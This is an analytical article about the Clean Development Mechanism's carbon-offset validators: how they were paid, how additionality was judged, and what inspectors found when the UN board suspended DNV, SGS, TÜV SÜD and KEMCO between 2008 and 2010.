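# Suspensions of Clean Development Mechanism validators for deficient carbon offset audits

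## How carbon offset projects were approved, and who paid the validators

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is the carbon offset scheme of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. A project that cuts emissions in a developing country, such as a wind farm, can earn credits that an industrialised country can count towards its own limit. Each credit, called a certified emission reduction (CER), represents one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The United Nations left most of the checking to private auditing firms, officially called "designated operational entities" and commonly known as validators.

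In most cases, project developers chose and paid the validators. In November 2008 the scheme's governing body, the CDM Executive Board (the Board), suspended the largest validator, Det Norske Veritas (DNV). *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), an assessment for the conservation group WWF, reports that the Board had suspended four validators by May 2010, including the Swiss-owned firm SGS. Companies that develop AI models now pay outside organisations to test them, so it matters outside climate policy too how much of the deficient auditing came from the way validators were paid and how much from weak supervision.

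### Sellers and buyers

Developers contracted to sell about 389 million CERs in 2008, for roughly $6.5 billion. *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2009*, a World Bank survey (Capoor and Ambrosi 2009), put the average price at $16.78. Most of the contracts promised payment on delivery, so the projects may eventually have received a quite different amount. Traders also resold CERs among themselves, in a secondary market worth another $26 billion.

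Chinese projects supplied 84% of the 2008 volume. Most of the buyers were European companies, many of them power utilities. The European Union's emissions trading system required them to cover their emissions with allowances but let them use CERs for part of the total.

A utility that bought a CER needed a unit its regulator would accept, and the regulator accepted any CER the Board had issued, whatever had happened at the project. The developer needed the sale. The host country had no emissions limit under the Protocol, so an overstated reduction there created no shortfall in its national accounts that someone would later have to make up. If a CER represented no real reduction, the utility emitted an extra tonne with no matching cut elsewhere, but the utility and the developer still got what they had bargained for.

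Buyers did not necessarily ignore the quality of projects. Some told Capoor and Ambrosi that they paid more for wind credits because wind projects had moved quickly through the Board. Capoor and Ambrosi also report that Chinese wind projects, which faced growing doubts about whether they needed the credits, had recently failed to find buyers at the price the Chinese government recommended. Some buyers may have been concerned about their reputations. But both observations are consistent with buyers worrying mainly about whether the Board would approve a project, rather than whether it reduced emissions.

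### From design document to credits

The UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2005), a decision by the countries that had joined the Kyoto Protocol, sets out the rules for approval. The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. An invented example, a hydroelectric plant in a country that burns a lot of coal, will illustrate the rules.

The developer first writes a project design document, at its own expense. The document describes the plant and sets a baseline, which is the emissions that would occur without the project. Here, those would come from the coal plants whose electricity the dam replaces. The developer must calculate the baseline with a method the Board has approved, or win approval for a new one. The document also contains a monitoring plan and the argument that the project would not go ahead without the credits. The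 host government confirms in writing that it takes part voluntarily and that the project helps the country develop sustainably.

The proposed project then goes through validation, which checks whether it meets the CDM rules. The developer selects a validator and signs a contract with it. The validator publishes the design document, takes comments for 30 days and then decides whether to approve the project. If it rejects the project, it gives the developer its reasons, and the developer may revise the project and try again. Otherwise, it sends the Board a report with a request for registration, so the Board receives requests only for projects that a validator has approved.

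Registration, the Board's formal acceptance of the project, becomes final automatically eight weeks after the Board receives the request, unless a country involved in the project or at least three Board members ask for a review. The plant can then earn CERs for ten years, or for seven years with up to two renewals, for a maximum of 21 years.

Once the plant is running, the developer's own staff read the meters and keep the records that the monitoring plan requires. From time to time the developer hires a validator again, this time for verification, which checks whether the plant achieved the reductions it reports. The validator reviews the records, inspects the site if it thinks this appropriate, and subtracts actual emissions from baseline emissions, adjusting for any emissions that the project has shifted elsewhere. It then certifies the total in writing.

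Different firms should normally validate and verify a project, although the Board can grant exceptions. This separation was weaker in practice because few firms were accredited. Green (2008), in *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism*, found that only eight of the eighteen firms accredited in April 2008 could do any verification. In mining and in metal production, only two firms held accreditation, so each was bound to review the other's work, and Green notes the temptation to trade favours.

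The certificate is also a request to the Board to issue the same number of CERs. Issuance becomes final after 15 days unless a country involved or three Board members ask for a review, which may consider only fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the validator. The registry administrator then places the CERs in the participants' accounts, minus a share for the scheme's administrative costs and a levy to help vulnerable countries adapt to climate change. The UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2001) set that levy at 2% and exempted projects in the least developed countries.

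Sources disagree about who paid the validator. Schneider and Mohr write that project developers and operators contract and pay validators. Green writes that the purchaser of the credits, usually a government, pays for both validation and verification. The UNFCCC rules specify only that "project participants" select the validator and contract with it, and that phrase can cover a buyer who joins the application. Green's account can hardly describe the typical project of 2008, when private companies did nearly 90% of the buying, but it may be partly right. Capoor and Ambrosi mention deals in which the parties' arrangements over the cost of the design document and the validation lowered the net price of a CER, which suggests that some buyers advanced the fee and recovered it through the price. Who paid made little difference to the validator's incentives, since developer and buyer both wanted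 the project approved.

A few firms did most of the validation. Green counted 728 projects that the Board had registered by early July 2007. DNV had validated 374 of them (51%), the German firm TÜV SÜD 174 (24%) and SGS 92 (13%). DNV's share was still close to half in February 2009, according to a trade press report, SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009).

### Additionality

A project is additional if it brings emissions below the level that would have occurred without it. The whole scheme depends on this requirement. If the developer would have built the hydro plant without the credits, none of its CERs represents an additional reduction in emissions, even if the meters are perfect. A faulty meter would usually invalidate only some of the CERs.

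Developers have to argue for additionality indirectly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the credits. They can show that the credits help the project overcome some barrier, or that the project would have been a poor investment without them. The second argument is called investment analysis. The developer calculates the project's return without income from CERs and compares it with a benchmark, the return that an ordinary investor would demand. If the return is below the benchmark, the argument is that nobody would have built the project for the electricity alone.

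Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that the hydro plant costs $100 million and earns $12 million a year for 20 years. Its rate of return is the discount rate *r* at which those 20 payments are together worth exactly what the plant cost:

100 = 12 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−20] / *r*

The plant's return is about 10.3%. Against a benchmark of 8%, it is a good investment without any credits, so it is not additional. If the developer assumes the plant will sell 22% less electricity, yearly income drops to $9.36 million, the return drops to about 6.9%, and the plant counts as additional, although only the sales assumption has changed. The developer doesn't need to assume a drop that large, since a drop of about 15% already lowers the return to 8%.

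If the plant earned 100,000 CERs a year and sold them all at the 2008 average price, these CDM credits would bring in about $1.7 million a year. That would raise the return on the lower forecast from 6.9% to about 9.1%, enough to turn a bad investment into a good one.

The lower forecast is not necessarily dishonest, since rivers have dry years and a grid operator may not take all the power on offer. An engineer could defend either figure, depending on how cautious they were, and a developer might well show the higher one to its bank. The validator has to decide which forecast to believe, usually knowing less about the river than the developer does. The benchmark is also open to argument, and if it were set at 11%, the plant would be additional on either forecast.

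The verifier later calculates reductions with the procedures in the registered design document, so it takes the baseline as given and does not settle the matter. If the plant does sell the full amount of electricity, it is credited with replacing more coal power and earns more certified emission reductions (CERs).

Schneider and Mohr found that failure to demonstrate additionality was the main reason the Board reviewed or rejected projects that validators had approved. They singled out investment analysis as particularly problematic and described data manipulation as a difficult issue. They also faulted the Board's guidance, which they considered unclear enough for the Board and validators to read differently. An approval that the Board later overturned might therefore reflect an honest reading of a vague rule, carelessness, or a wish to please the client.

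### Duties, inspections and penalties

To gain accreditation, a firm had to employ enough competent people for the type and volume of its work, with expertise in baselines, monitoring and environmental auditing. It also needed insurance, the means to cover its liabilities, and written procedures for quality control and complaints, and it could not have a pending court case for malpractice or fraud.

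The UNFCCC's conflict-of-interest rules required a validator to demonstrate that neither it nor its subcontractors had any "real or potential conflict of interest" with the participants in a project. If it belonged to a larger company, it had to declare every CDM project in which that company was involved. It also had to show that it and its staff took no part in commercial or financial processes that might influence their judgement. Read literally, this last condition would rule out a fee from the developer, but the decision that set these rules also has the participants select the validator and sign the contract. The drafters seem to have had ownership, financing and consultancy in mind, and to have accepted the fee as a normal part of auditing.

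The Board supervises the CDM. Its ten members come from countries that are parties to the Protocol and may not have a financial interest in any CDM project or validator. The Board accredits validators, registers projects and issues credits. The Accreditation Panel, a group of experts, advises it on the validators. The secretariat, the UNFCCC's permanent staff, checks that applications are complete and passes reports between the inspectors, the Panel and the validators.

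Accreditation lasted three years, but the CDM Executive Board could order a spot check, an unscheduled inspection, at any time. The *Procedure for Accrediting Operational Entities by the Executive Board*, in a version that postdates DNV's suspension, lists events that can trigger one, including a request for review of a project, a change in the firm's ownership or staff, a recommendation from the Panel, and a formal complaint from a rival validator, a non-governmental organisation or a member of the public. The validator pays for the inspection, as the developer pays for validation, but the Panel sets up the inspection team.

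After the inspection, the Panel recommends that the validator keep its accreditation, be suspended from some kinds of work, be suspended from all work, or lose its accreditation permanently. The validator has a right to a hearing before the Board decides. Under the 2005 rules, the Protocol's member countries make the final decision on suspension or withdrawal at their annual meeting, but the Board's recommendation takes effect immediately.

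The heaviest penalty in the rules was for credits that the Board should never have issued. Suspending a validator did not by itself affect the projects it had approved. But if significant deficiencies were found in one of its reports, the Board decided whether to appoint a different validator to review the case at the suspended firm's expense. If the review found that the project had received too many CERs, the suspended firm had 30 days to acquire credits equal to the excess and hand them over for cancellation. For the invented hydro plant, five years of wrongly issued CERs would come to 500,000, or about $8.4 million at the 2008 average price. The buyers would keep the CERs they had bought. The obligation applied only to a validator whose accreditation the Board had suspended or withdrawn, so a firm in good standing owed nothing under this rule, however many excess CERs resulted from its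 reports.

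## What the inspectors found at DNV, SGS, TÜV SÜD and KEMCO

The four suspended validators were DNV, SGS, TÜV SÜD and the much smaller Korea Energy Management Corporation (KEMCO), which the Board suspended in only some sectors. The two- or three-page summaries the Board published of each case are the main public evidence of what was wrong inside the firms.

| Validator | Suspended | Reinstated | Duration | Type of inspection | Work affected |
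|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV | 28 November 2008 | 13 February 2009 | 11 weeks | Spot check | All |
| SGS | 11 September 2009 | 4 December 2009 | 12 weeks | Spot check | All |
| TÜV SÜD | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks | Performance assessment | All |
| KEMCO | 26 March 2010 | 30 July 2010 | 18 weeks | Re-accreditation assessment | 12 of 15 sectors |

None of the four files identifies a credit that the Board should not have issued, and the Board did not order any firm to replace credits in these cases.

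### DNV

In October 2008 the Board ordered spot checks on two validators, which an agenda note from the CDM Executive Board left unnamed. One was DNV and the other was a smaller firm, the Japan Consulting Institute. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* cites the procedure that allows such checks but gives no reason for choosing DNV. Inspectors visited its Oslo office in early November and recorded five non-conformities:

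1. The CDM sorts projects into 15 broad sectors, such as energy industries and chemical industries, and each sector contains several technical areas. DNV had not analysed what expertise each technical area needed, and it assigned experts to teams by sector alone.
2. DNV had not decided how often to audit its own CDM work. It did not follow the audit plan it had, and it did not audit all the regional offices that handled CDM projects. It had no evidence that it had corrected the problems found in one internal audit.
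3. DNV's management review set no deadline and named nobody responsible for most of the actions it called for. The inspectors saw no evidence that managers had followed up internal audits and earlier decisions, or had considered the issues that arose when the Board asked to review DNV's projects.
4. The inspectors examined a sample of five projects and found a lack of evidence that the sector experts named on the validation teams had contributed anything. In three cases DNV had no record of a contract review, the check that a firm has the people for a job before it takes it on. In three cases it had no record of how it had picked the team.
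5. DNV had not documented its grounds for approving validation and verification work. For one validation it had no evidence of a technical review, in which a colleague outside the team checks the work. The person who approved one verification was not qualified to do so.

DNV contested some of the findings at a hearing. It questioned whether the rules on technical areas were clear and argued that its procedures did not require it to document contract reviews or the choice of teams. On other points it offered remedies, including a three-year plan for internal audits, and it sent the inspectors more evidence after their visit. The Board told DNV to address all five findings and concluded that its "validation activities could not be demonstrated to be based on appropriate sectoral expertise".

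DNV had a point that the rule on technical areas was unclear. The Board based its ruling on an appendix to its list of sectors and on a general requirement that validators have access to technical knowledge. The CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-third meeting report* (2010) shows that in March 2010 the Board was still asking the Accreditation Panel to work harder on defining technical areas and the competence they required. The Panel didn't propose an approach until that July. But the unclear rule doesn't explain why DNV failed to follow its own audit plan, or why an unqualified person approved a verification.

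DNV's chief executive, Henrik Madsen, publicly accepted that the firm had to improve in some areas but called the suspension "a strong reaction" and said it had come as a surprise. A spokeswoman told Reuters, in *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*, that DNV had lost no clients and expected to be back in business in January. The Board's chairman, Rajesh Kumar Sethi, thought the firm could recover within a couple of months, so he evidently considered the faults fixable. In a statement summarised in Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*, DNV said the findings concerned internal audits, documentation of staff competence, and "emerging requirements". This fairly described most of the findings but omitted the unqualified approver.

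The Board did not suspend the Japan Consulting Institute, although inspectors had found non-conformities there too. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-fourth meeting report* (2008), the firm said at its hearing that it had already corrected them and gave "substantial and detailed evidence". The Board sent the Panel to verify the claim and later closed the case. It did not list the Japanese firm's non-conformities, so an outsider can't tell whether DNV's faults were worse or DNV was just slower to fix them.

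The CDM Executive Board reinstated DNV on 13 February 2009. Its *Forty-fifth meeting report* (2009) set two conditions: a follow-up visit within three months, and a check on five projects picked at random by the Panel from DNV's submissions. At the same meeting the Board rejected five projects, all of which DNV had audited, according to River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*, a post by a campaigner against large dams. DNV could not file new requests while it was suspended, so it must have approved those projects before the suspension.

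### SGS

The SGS case began in 2009, when the Board was considering a request for deviation, which asks permission for a project to depart from an approved method or plan. The request seemed inconsistent with information the Board had already received in two requests for credits and a request to revise the project's monitoring plan. According to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions*, this raised concerns about the quality of SGS's verification work, and the Board ordered a spot check.

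The Board did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of CERs already issued. This conclusion covered only one project, and it was not the inspectors' job to recalculate the other credits that SGS had verified.

The inspectors went to SGS's office in Camberley, in southern England, and recorded six non-conformities:

1. SGS lacked evidence that anyone independent had reviewed its requests to revise the monitoring plans of two projects. Its internal technical review had also failed to catch the inconsistencies in its filings on one project.
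2. More generally, its technical reviewers were not catching gaps in the draft reports that validation and verification teams gave them.
3. SGS did not thoroughly apply its contract review procedure, or the form on which it was supposed to identify the staff available for each job.
4. SGS had little or no evidence of how some staff had acquired the competence for which it had approved them. It had not identified the technical areas within some sectors. It approved people on "anecdotal evidences", mainly their participation in earlier audits, when the accreditation standard required working experience.
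5. SGS audited its lead assessors, but its reports did not use the shortcomings it found as a basis for improvement.
6. In some cases SGS did not effectively use its appraisals of assessors' performance when it evaluated their competence.

SGS responded largely by changing its system. It told the Board that it had revised its procedures and forms, defined technical areas for every sector, made experience outside auditing compulsory for experts, and would reassess the competence of all its staff. It had carried out some of these changes and expected to finish the rest by the end of October. The Board noted that the inspectors had not yet assessed any of the changes and suspended SGS until they had done so on site.

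The Board was stricter with SGS than with the Japan Consulting Institute, which had kept its accreditation although the Panel had not yet verified its corrections. This may be because SGS had admitted that some of its corrections were unfinished.

SGS's public reaction was milder than DNV's. It hoped to resolve the issues quickly, according to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009). The CDM Executive Board lifted the suspension twelve weeks later and ordered a follow-up visit within three months. It told the inspectors to pay particular attention to technical review and staff competence, according to its *Fifty-first meeting report* (2009).

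### TÜV SÜD and KEMCO

At the meeting where it reinstated SGS, the Board ordered spot checks on TÜV SÜD and another German firm, TÜV NORD, which passed. Eco-Business, in *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, reported that spot checks had also led to the action against TÜV SÜD and KEMCO, but the Board's files give different origins. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the suspension* attributes the findings to a performance assessment, an inspection of how a validator handles actual projects. The timing fits, because two validators had already appealed against the Panel's recommendations by February 2010, while the spot checks were still under way. The CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-second meeting report* (2010) does not name them, but they were almost certainly TÜV SÜD and KEMCO, because the Board's decisions on both cite the outcome of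 an appeal.

The assessors were checking whether TÜV SÜD had carried out earlier corrective actions when they noticed that it had withdrawn several projects. They investigated and concluded that the firm had given some of these projects a positive validation opinion despite its concerns about additionality. The Board found TÜV SÜD's corrective actions unsatisfactory. It agreed with the Panel that the episode cast doubt on the firm's ability to deliver "a sound opinion that was not influenced by undue pressure".

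This is the most serious finding in the four files, because a validator had vouched for projects while doubting that they deserved any credits. The Board did not say which projects were involved, how many there were, what the concerns were, or who had applied the pressure. The developer is the obvious candidate, but managers who wanted faster work or more revenue could also have pressed a team to approve. The Board also did not explain why TÜV SÜD withdrew the projects. The firm may have changed its mind about them or expected the Board to reject them.

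The Board's other objection was that TÜV SÜD accepted three months of working experience in a technical area as enough to qualify staff. The Board agreed that this did not ensure confidence in their competence.

TÜV SÜD lost its appeal. The appeal panel concluded that the firm's questions were not substantiated, but it also reviewed the case and made its own recommendations. The Board complained that this exceeded the panel's mandate and left the recommendations out of its decision. It told TÜV SÜD to analyse the root cause of the failures and correct them within six months or lose its accreditation. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-fifth meeting report* (2010), the Board lifted the suspension on 30 July, with another assessment due within three months.

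Outsiders had little warning of the problems at TÜV SÜD. In May 2009 it shared the top grade, only a D, in a rating of five validators by Öko-Institut (2009).

The CDM Executive Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the suspension* gives two reasons for refusing KEMCO's application to renew its accreditation. KEMCO had still not fully built the requirements of the Board's manual for validators into its system, "despite the many opportunities" it had received. The Board had adopted that manual in November 2008, at the meeting where it suspended DNV. KEMCO also let staff qualify through energy auditing alone, which the Board considered contrary to the accreditation standard.

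KEMCO's accreditation ran until March 2012. The Board left it in force for energy industries, energy demand and chemical industries, and suspended it in the other twelve sectors. The split roughly matched the finding about qualifications, since energy auditors could be expected to understand energy projects, though it is less clear why the Board kept chemicals. The practical effect was small because KEMCO had validated 0.8% of all projects and verified only one, Eco-Business reported, while TÜV SÜD had validated 1,147, nearly a fifth of the total.

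### What a suspended firm could still do

The terms were almost the same for all four firms, except that KEMCO's applied only in the twelve sectors. A suspended validator could still:

- answer questions about requests for registration or credits that it had filed before the suspension, including in a review;
- send the Board any documents it had asked for as the outcome of an earlier review;
- go on validating and verifying projects under existing contracts.

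A suspended validator could not publish a new design document for comment or a monitoring report, or file a new request for registration or credits. It also could not ask the Board to renew a project's crediting period or revise its monitoring plan. From the SGS case onwards, the Board also barred new requests for deviations and for changes to a project's design.

A suspended firm could therefore keep most of its staff working, and presumably keep charging for their work. DNV said afterwards, according to the trade publication SWZ Maritime, that work on current projects had continued as usual, with only a limited number delayed. But it also could not work under two other offset schemes, Joint Implementation and the Voluntary Carbon Standard, until the Board reinstated it.

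Clients bore much of the harm from a suspension. EcoSecurities, a company that developed offset projects and traded credits, was using DNV for 15 projects in verification, from which it expected 460,000 CERs in the first quarter of 2009. It had another 34 in validation, expected to yield 9.14 million CERs before 2012. EcoSecurities' *Statement re DNV temporary suspension* (2008) warned investors of possible delays but added that the company had more than enough credits in hand or on firm order for its December deliveries. The CDM Executive Board later accepted that a suspension would inevitably affect projects, and it widened the options for partially suspending a validator.

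The effect on the credit market is harder to judge. When the Board suspended SGS, analysts told Recharge that prices could rise. SGS mattered to supply because it had verified about 35% of the 350 million tonnes of reductions made by that December, according to Reuters' *UN panel rejects China windfarms lifts suspension*. *SGS UK suspension prompts CantorCO2e auction* reported that the trading firm CantorCO2e sold 333,067 CERs at €12.02 each. The firm said slow validation had already made issued credits scarce and the suspension had worsened the shortage. As a seller, it had an interest in emphasizing that shortage. Six months later, an analyst at IDEAcarbon expected TÜV SÜD's suspension to have no immediate effect on prices, because the queue for issuance was long enough for other firms' credits to replace the delayed ones.

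At least one firm was accused of breaking the terms of its suspension. In Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension*, the campaign group CDM Watch complained that TÜV SÜD had published the design document of a Brazilian project called Plantar for comment in April 2010, three weeks into its suspension. The terms appeared to forbid this, but they allowed TÜV SÜD to supply documents that the Board had requested after a review. The Board had put Plantar under review because an earlier comment period had been too short, so the new comment period may have fallen under that exception.

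### Press accounts

Journalists relied mostly on the official findings but often made them sound stronger. In *UN suspends carbon-trading auditor* (2008), Fortson and Leake of the Sunday Times wrote that DNV "was unable to prove that its agents had properly vetted projects". This is close to the Board's own conclusion, but it leaves out that the inspectors had looked at five projects and that DNV disputed whether it had to keep some of the missing records.

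A DNV employee without proper qualifications had approved one verification. Separately, the Board concluded that DNV could not demonstrate that its validations rested on appropriate expertise, because evidence of the sector experts' work was missing. Nature News, in an extract reprinted in Opinion Dominion's *Offset disarray* (2008), presented the second finding as a result of the first, which made it appear that one unqualified employee had undermined DNV's validations generally.

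Press coverage of SGS strayed further from the inspectors' findings. The inspectors had found "no or insufficient evidence" of how some staff had become competent, and no evidence of independent review for two requests to revise monitoring plans. Fortson and Warren's *Carbon-trading market hit by UN suspension of clean-energy auditor* (2009) reported that SGS had failed to prove that staff had properly vetted projects "or even that they were qualified to do so". The next day, *Who will point out that the CDM emperor has no clothes?* (2009), on the blog Global Dashboard, repeated the passage as more proof that the CDM was a bad policy. In Energy Risk's later *Carbon traders concerned over SGS UK suspension*, the accusation was that SGS had failed to audit projects sufficiently and had employed staff who were not properly qualified, not just that it had failed to prove otherwise.

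Fortson and Warren also wrote that SGS had already fixed the faults, but the firm had told the Board that some of the work would last until the end of October. Reuters wrongly reported in December that the Board had suspended SGS for submitting inconsistent information. The inconsistency had prompted the inspection, but the Board suspended SGS for the six non-conformities.

The newspapers also suggested that the firms had too much work, which the files do not mention. Simon Shaw, whose company invested in CDM projects, told Fortson and Leake that DNV had been unable to resource its work properly and that his company had begun using other validators. Fortson and Warren reported that much of DNV's workload then moved to SGS, which could not cope. The skipped reviews and patchy contract checks recorded in the files are what one might expect at an overstretched firm. But a sudden transfer of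 work on that scale seems doubtful, because DNV kept its existing contracts during its eleven-week suspension and claimed to have lost no clients. SGS may have been gaining business from DNV over a longer period.

### Missing records, missing competence and wrong conclusions

The non-conformities fall into three kinds, any of which can occur without the others. A firm may do an audit properly but keep no record of it, assign the audit to people who lack the expertise, or reach the wrong conclusion.

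The findings against DNV mostly concern records and internal management. The inspectors found no evidence that a sector expert had contributed, so neither they nor the Board could tell whether the expert never looked at the project or gave advice that nobody recorded. That is a serious weakness in an auditor, since the Board relied on validators' reports and had few other ways to check them. But it is not evidence that any of the five projects was bad. The clearest lapse in competence was using an unqualified approver for one verification.

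SGS's file contains more about competence and comes closer to showing that the work itself was poor. The firm's internal reviewers had missed contradictory information about a real project, as well as gaps in other reports. However, the Board said the known inconsistency had not changed the number of credits.

KEMCO's file concerns competence and the firm's failure to adopt the manual. Neither objection identifies a mistaken decision on a project.

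TÜV SÜD was the only one of the four validators whose opinions the Board criticised, and the only one for which it mentioned pressure. The assessors found that the firm had given an opinion at odds with its own doubts, which is troubling whether or not the doubts were correct. The Board did not establish that the projects failed the additionality test. CDM Watch went further than these findings when it asked the Board to publish the validation reports, calling the projects "non-additional projects".

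The findings don't show that DNV, SGS and KEMCO were free from pressure. An inspector can discover that a validator approved a project against its better judgement only if there is some trace of that judgement, such as a memo or a candid employee. TÜV SÜD evidently left one. A firm that did not document its grounds for approval, as DNV did not, would be much harder to catch. The spot checks at DNV and SGS also tested whether the firms still met the accreditation requirements, and a firm can meet most of those with good procedures and qualified staff but still give way to a client on a close decision.

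There was some evidence of pressure elsewhere. According to DW's *The carbon trade*, auditors had to bid against one another for projects and risked losing future contracts if they failed to satisfy developers. One developer was suing an auditor in the Chinese courts after the auditor did not recommend its project. Auditors replied that the conflict of interest did not affect their assessments, because a mistake would lead to a slow review by the Board and damage their reputation. The four files contain no information about fees, bids or clients' demands, so they do not show whether such pressure affected the audits.

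### How far the four files can be trusted

The files are good evidence that inspectors visited or assessed these firms, found specific breaches of the accreditation requirements, and gave the firms a chance to respond before the Board decided. Representatives of DNV and SGS signed the findings at the end of the visits. The two firms suspended in March 2010 also appealed and lost.

The files are much weaker evidence about how common such breaches were. The Board inspected SGS because something already looked wrong, and it may have had similar grounds for inspecting DNV, so the validators were not a random sample. DNV had validated hundreds of projects, but the inspectors sampled only five and found no contract review for three of them. Even if they picked those five at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of projects without a review runs from about 15% to 95%.

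Some of the problems extended beyond the four firms. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (September 2009) expressed "a general concern" about whether validators and applicants were meeting the competence requirements. The Panel handled individual cases confidentially and gave no figures.

The verdicts also depended on which inspection a firm underwent. At its *Forty-sixth meeting*, in March 2009, the CDM Executive Board re-accredited DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD for three years in all 15 sectors, after all three had passed on-site assessments. It suspended SGS less than six months later and TÜV SÜD a year later. According to the Board, KEMCO passed a performance assessment in December 2009, was refused re-accreditation in March 2010 and failed another performance assessment in May. The results may have differed partly because firms deteriorated or inspections examined different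 things, but the inspectors were probably inconsistent as well, since in March 2010 the Board asked for better training to make their work more consistent.

Outsiders also cannot fill the gaps by looking at the validators' other decisions. The scheme's website listed positive validation reports but not negative ones, according to River Resource Hub's *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*, so researchers could not see which projects DNV had turned down. Those refusals would be some of the best evidence that DNV was willing to disappoint a client.

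Finally, the files cannot be used to isolate the effect of developer payment, because all the inspected validators worked under the same payment arrangement. TÜV NORD and the Japan Consulting Institute followed the same hiring rules as the four suspended firms and kept their accreditation, so payment by clients evidently did not make suspension inevitable. It could still have lowered standards at all six firms.

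## How the Board supervised validators before and after the suspensions

The Board found faults at validators well before it suspended DNV. The Taipei Times (2007) quoted Board minutes recording non-conformities at three companies in their competence to validate and verify, quality controls, handling of contracts and compliance with their own procedures. Inspectors later found much the same faults at DNV and SGS. If either firm was among the three, the first round of corrections had not worked; otherwise, the Board already had reason to suspect that the problems were widespread. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true, because the Board did not name the validators it spot-checked until November 2008.

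### Spot checks on unnamed firms

In August 2008 the Board closed two spot-check cases from the second half of 2007. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Forty-First Meeting Report* (2008) gives each case one paragraph, which states that "a DOE" had corrected its non-conformities and would keep its accreditation. Neither paragraph identifies the firm, the faults or the corrections. The two firms may have been among the three companies in the press report.

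Schneider and Mohr counted 11 spot checks in the Board's meeting reports up to mid-2010. Six were on firms the Board had named: DNV, the Japan Consulting Institute, SGS, TÜV NORD, TÜV SÜD and KEMCO (although the Board's file on KEMCO refers to a re-accreditation assessment). That leaves about five earlier checks on unnamed firms, and none of those checks led to a suspension.

Secrecy removed much of the penalty for failing a check. Developers wanted approvals that the Board would accept, so they had reason to avoid validators that had failed, but in 2007 they could not find out which ones had. Schneider and Mohr saw no good reason for the secrecy, since the Board already published its experts' recommendations on proposed calculation methods, and those recommendations also concerned particular developers.

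The Board also had no fixed rule for choosing which validators to inspect. It ordered checks case by case, when a project review found a serious problem. SGS had objected to this vagueness years before its own suspension. In a 2006 letter to the Board, *Call for input on the revised procedure for accrediting operational entities*, SGS pointed out that a draft procedure listed some triggers for a spot check but allowed others, while the validator paid the whole cost. It asked for clearer triggers and suggested letting the validator respond before a check began or pay only if the complaint proved justified.

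Because the Board chose which validators to spot-check case by case, it missed the firm with the worst record. Bureau Veritas Certification came last in Schneider and Mohr's 2010 rating, which was based on what the Board did with projects that validators had approved. They found it "astonishing" that the firm had not faced a spot check in recent years. According to IISD, a research institute that covers UN environmental negotiations, the Board renewed Bureau Veritas's accreditation in March 2010, at the meeting where it suspended TÜV SÜD. The differences between the rated firms were fairly small, and Bureau Veritas presumably had to pass an assessment to be re-accredited, so the omission is less serious than the ranking alone suggests. Still, a regulator that used its own decisions to choose targets would probably have checked Bureau Veritas first.

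### Follow-up after reinstatement

The Board suspended DNV for 11 weeks and SGS for 12, but it did not close either case when it reinstated the firm. Two weeks after DNV's reinstatement, the CDM Accreditation Panel (2009) chose projects for monitoring, in a report that still referred to DNV only as "the entity under spot-check". The Panel was still considering DNV's progress in September 2009. According to Schneider and Mohr, the Board closed the case on 12 February 2010, one day short of a year after reinstating DNV. The SGS case ran from 17 July 2009 to 28 May 2010, ending almost six months after the firm's reinstatement.

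The Board continued to check on firms after they had promised to improve, but it is harder to judge how well it did so. The follow-up on DNV took a year, which is a long time for a visit that was due within three months and a check on five projects. The delay may have been DNV's fault, or the Panel may have been short of staff, since it complained in the same September report about how long it took to hire and deploy people. The Board renewed DNV's accreditation in March 2009, before the follow-up was finished.

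The Panel reported confidentially to the Board on DNV, and the Board did not publish the results of spot checks. The most useful fact would have been whether DNV had validated the five projects properly, because if it had, its new procedures were probably working.

### The non-compliance policy, 2007 to 2010

In July 2007 the Board decided to develop a policy for dealing with non-compliance systematically. The policy was still unfinished in December 2008, when the Protocol's member countries told the Board, in UNFCCC's *Further guidance relating to the clean development mechanism*, to complete it within a year and include transparent criteria for sanctions. They also told the Board to monitor validators continuously and publish regular statistics on their performance. They gave it new powers to suspend a validator from particular sectors or functions, and to recover the cost of a review if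 it rejected the project and the validator had repeatedly failed to comply.

In the same decision, the countries also noted "with serious concern" that registration and issuance were slow, and they urged validators to work faster while maintaining quality. This pressure gave the Board some reason to hesitate before suspending large validators.

On 11 September 2009, the day it suspended SGS, the Board adopted an outline titled *Policy framework to address non-compliance by designated operational entities*. The outline sorted failures into three grades, from isolated problems with little effect to those that threatened the credibility of the whole scheme. Possible sanctions were a warning, an extra performance assessment, a charge for the cost of reviews, a spot check, and full or partial suspension. The Board did not specify which failures would bring which sanction. It also made publishing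 the grades optional, although the countries had asked for published statistics.

CDM Watch wanted much stricter rules. Carbon Market Watch's *Non-compliance by DOEs should be sanctioned* called for compulsory publication, fines, a spot check after two reviews and automatic suspension after three failures to meet a key requirement. Automatic penalties would have made it harder to spare a firm because it was large. But a fixed limit penalises validators for handling more projects as well as for carelessness. A validator that failed on four of 200 projects would be suspended, while one that failed on two of five would not.

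The CDM Executive Board chose rates instead, and in December 2009 its *Implementation plan of the policy framework to monitor performance and address non-compliance* introduced two indicators. The first, I1, is the share of a validator's requests that the secretariat rejects because the documents are incomplete. The second, I2, measures how serious the problems are in requests that go to review. The secretariat would collect data over the winter, and the Board was to decide on the sanctions by May 2010.

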